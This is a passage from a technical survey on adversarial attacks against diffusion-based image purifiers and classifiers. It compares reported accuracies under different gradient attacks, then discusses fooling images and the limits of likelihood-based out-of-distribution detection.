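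Several groups have since repeated the test with gradients computed in other ways. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) compared BPDA with a full gradient, and *DiffAttack* (2023) processed the steps in segments and added a loss on the intermediate images. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026), Du, Hill and Cai stored only the image and the noise at each step and recomputed everything else during the backward pass, which takes longer but gives the exact gradient.

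| Attack on DiffPure-style purification, CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| BPDA, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | 81.45% |
| Adjoint method, as first reported | 70.64% |
| Full gradient, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | 46.84% |
| *DiffAttack*, as first reported | 46.88% |
| *DiffAttack*, rescored by Du and colleagues | 61.57% |
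| Exact gradient, by Du and colleagues | 42.75% |

BPDA, which had almost completely broken PixelDefend, was the least effective attack on the diffusion purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that the purifier noticeably changes even clean images, so BPDA gets a poor gradient by treating it as if it left images unchanged.

The two DiffAttack figures differ because the purifier adds new noise on every run, so the same image may get the right label on one run and the wrong one on the next. An evaluation that stops at the first wrong label overstates the attack's strength. Du and colleagues instead average the classifier's outputs over 50 runs. Errors in testing can exaggerate either the defence or the attack.

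The same procedure reduced accuracy to 35.29% for a second type of diffusion model, and to 6.08% for a purifier based on an energy model, a network that gives likely images a low energy. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues at almost the same perturbation budget. The networks and attacks differ, but diffusion purification no longer has a clear advantage over that 2017 defence.

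Newer purifiers have the same difficulty. *TARO* (2026) examines CLIPure, which cleans each image by optimising it at test time, and finds that robustness is seriously overestimated when the attack doesn't account for how the optimisation depends on the input. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web pages that AI agents read. Running its attack for longer on 20 pages lowered accuracy by a further 15 points for one purifier and 2.5 for another.

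These tests require a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that a successful attack on a diffusion purifier, starting from 64 correctly classified images, took two days on two A100 graphics processors. An earlier attempt with approximate gradients had failed. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another diffusion purifier, measures accuracy under attack on only 512 images because of the computation required. This may deter some attackers, but Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence isn't more robust just because attacks on it take longer.

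### Diffusion models as classifiers

A diffusion model that accepts a class label can also replace the classifier. The system adds noise to the input, asks the model to predict that noise under each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest average squared error:

predicted class = the c that minimises the average of ‖noise − predicted noise(x_t, t, c)‖²

This resembles Alirezaei and Tasdizen's method without the search for z. It is still slow because averaging over 100 noise samples for each of 1,000 classes takes 100,000 forward passes per image. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reported higher accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 than the best adversarially trained networks of the time. DiffPure's history is a reason to treat such results cautiously until other groups have tried to break them.

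### How these defences treat a fooling image

All the accuracy figures above are for altered versions of real images. A fooling image has no correct class to restore, so cleaning it can make the problem worse. If Defense-GAN receives static, it finds the digit most like the static and passes it to the classifier, which may correctly label that digit "3" with 99% confidence. The system has then given static a confident label, and the image the classifier received looks normal.

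A threshold on the reconstruction error should detect this static. Static made of 784 pixels with random values between 0 and 1 lies at an L2 distance of about 16 from any picture made only of black and white pixels. Real digits should be much closer to their reconstructions. Samangouei and colleagues proposed such a threshold, but they tested it on images altered by the fast gradient sign method, not on fooling images. It worked well for large perturbations and less well for very small ones.

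The same calculation shows why a defence needs to do more than choose the class with the lowest loss. All ten digits are about equally far from static, so small chance differences determine which has the lowest loss, and Alirezaei and Tasdizen's rule always returns a class. Their method already computes the loss, so it could easily refuse an input whose lowest loss is too high. A diffusion classifier has the same problem and could use a similar check. Diffusion purification also has no built-in way to refuse an input, and its output depends on how much noise it adds. Much of the original pattern may survive if the noise is slight, but heavy noise may cause the model to generate a plausible object that wasn't in the input.

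How well a threshold works also depends on how closely the generator's range matches the real images. In the three-input example, (1, 0, 1) has the highest possible confidence, 95%. Its projection is (0.5, 0.5, 1), which is 0.71 away, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject it. But (0, 0, 1) lies exactly in the range, so the threshold would accept it, with a confidence of 88%, even if no real input looks like it. Someone inverting the whole system would search for such inputs by raising the classifier's confidence and lowering the reconstruction error together. If the generator is good, the search should end at a recognisable image, which would no longer be a fooling image. If the generator is poor, the search will find inputs that it can produce but that don't look like real images.

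### Why high likelihood doesn't mean familiar

Some generative models also estimate the density p(x), which allows the simpler test that Nguyen and colleagues had suggested, of distrusting any input with a low p(x). In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) showed that this test can fail badly even without an attack. A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to SVHN's images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. They found similar reversals with other datasets and several types of model.

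In many dimensions, a point can have high density without resembling a typical sample. If 784 numbers are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the log-density of a point x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, which is highest when every number is zero. A typical sample has a squared length of about 784, so its density is about 10¹⁷⁰ times lower than at zero. Yet samples almost never fall near zero, because the region around it has so little volume. An all-zero input would pass any test that rejects only low-density inputs.

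Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed a *typicality test*, which rejects inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. This would catch the all-zero input, but the test checks only the likelihood, so in the normal-distribution example it accepts any point at a distance of 28 from zero, in any direction.

Two other replies adjust the likelihood. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, observed that simple images tend to get high likelihoods, and they correct for this using the size of the image file after ordinary compression. This correction matters for fooling images because the single-pixel search by Gupta and colleagues produces pictures that are almost entirely black. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide the likelihood by the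 likelihood under a second model, which is trained on corrupted images and mainly learns the background. Meinke and Hein's CCU relies on a similar comparison of two densities.

These corrections improve the detection of images from other datasets, but they still need testing with adaptive attacks.
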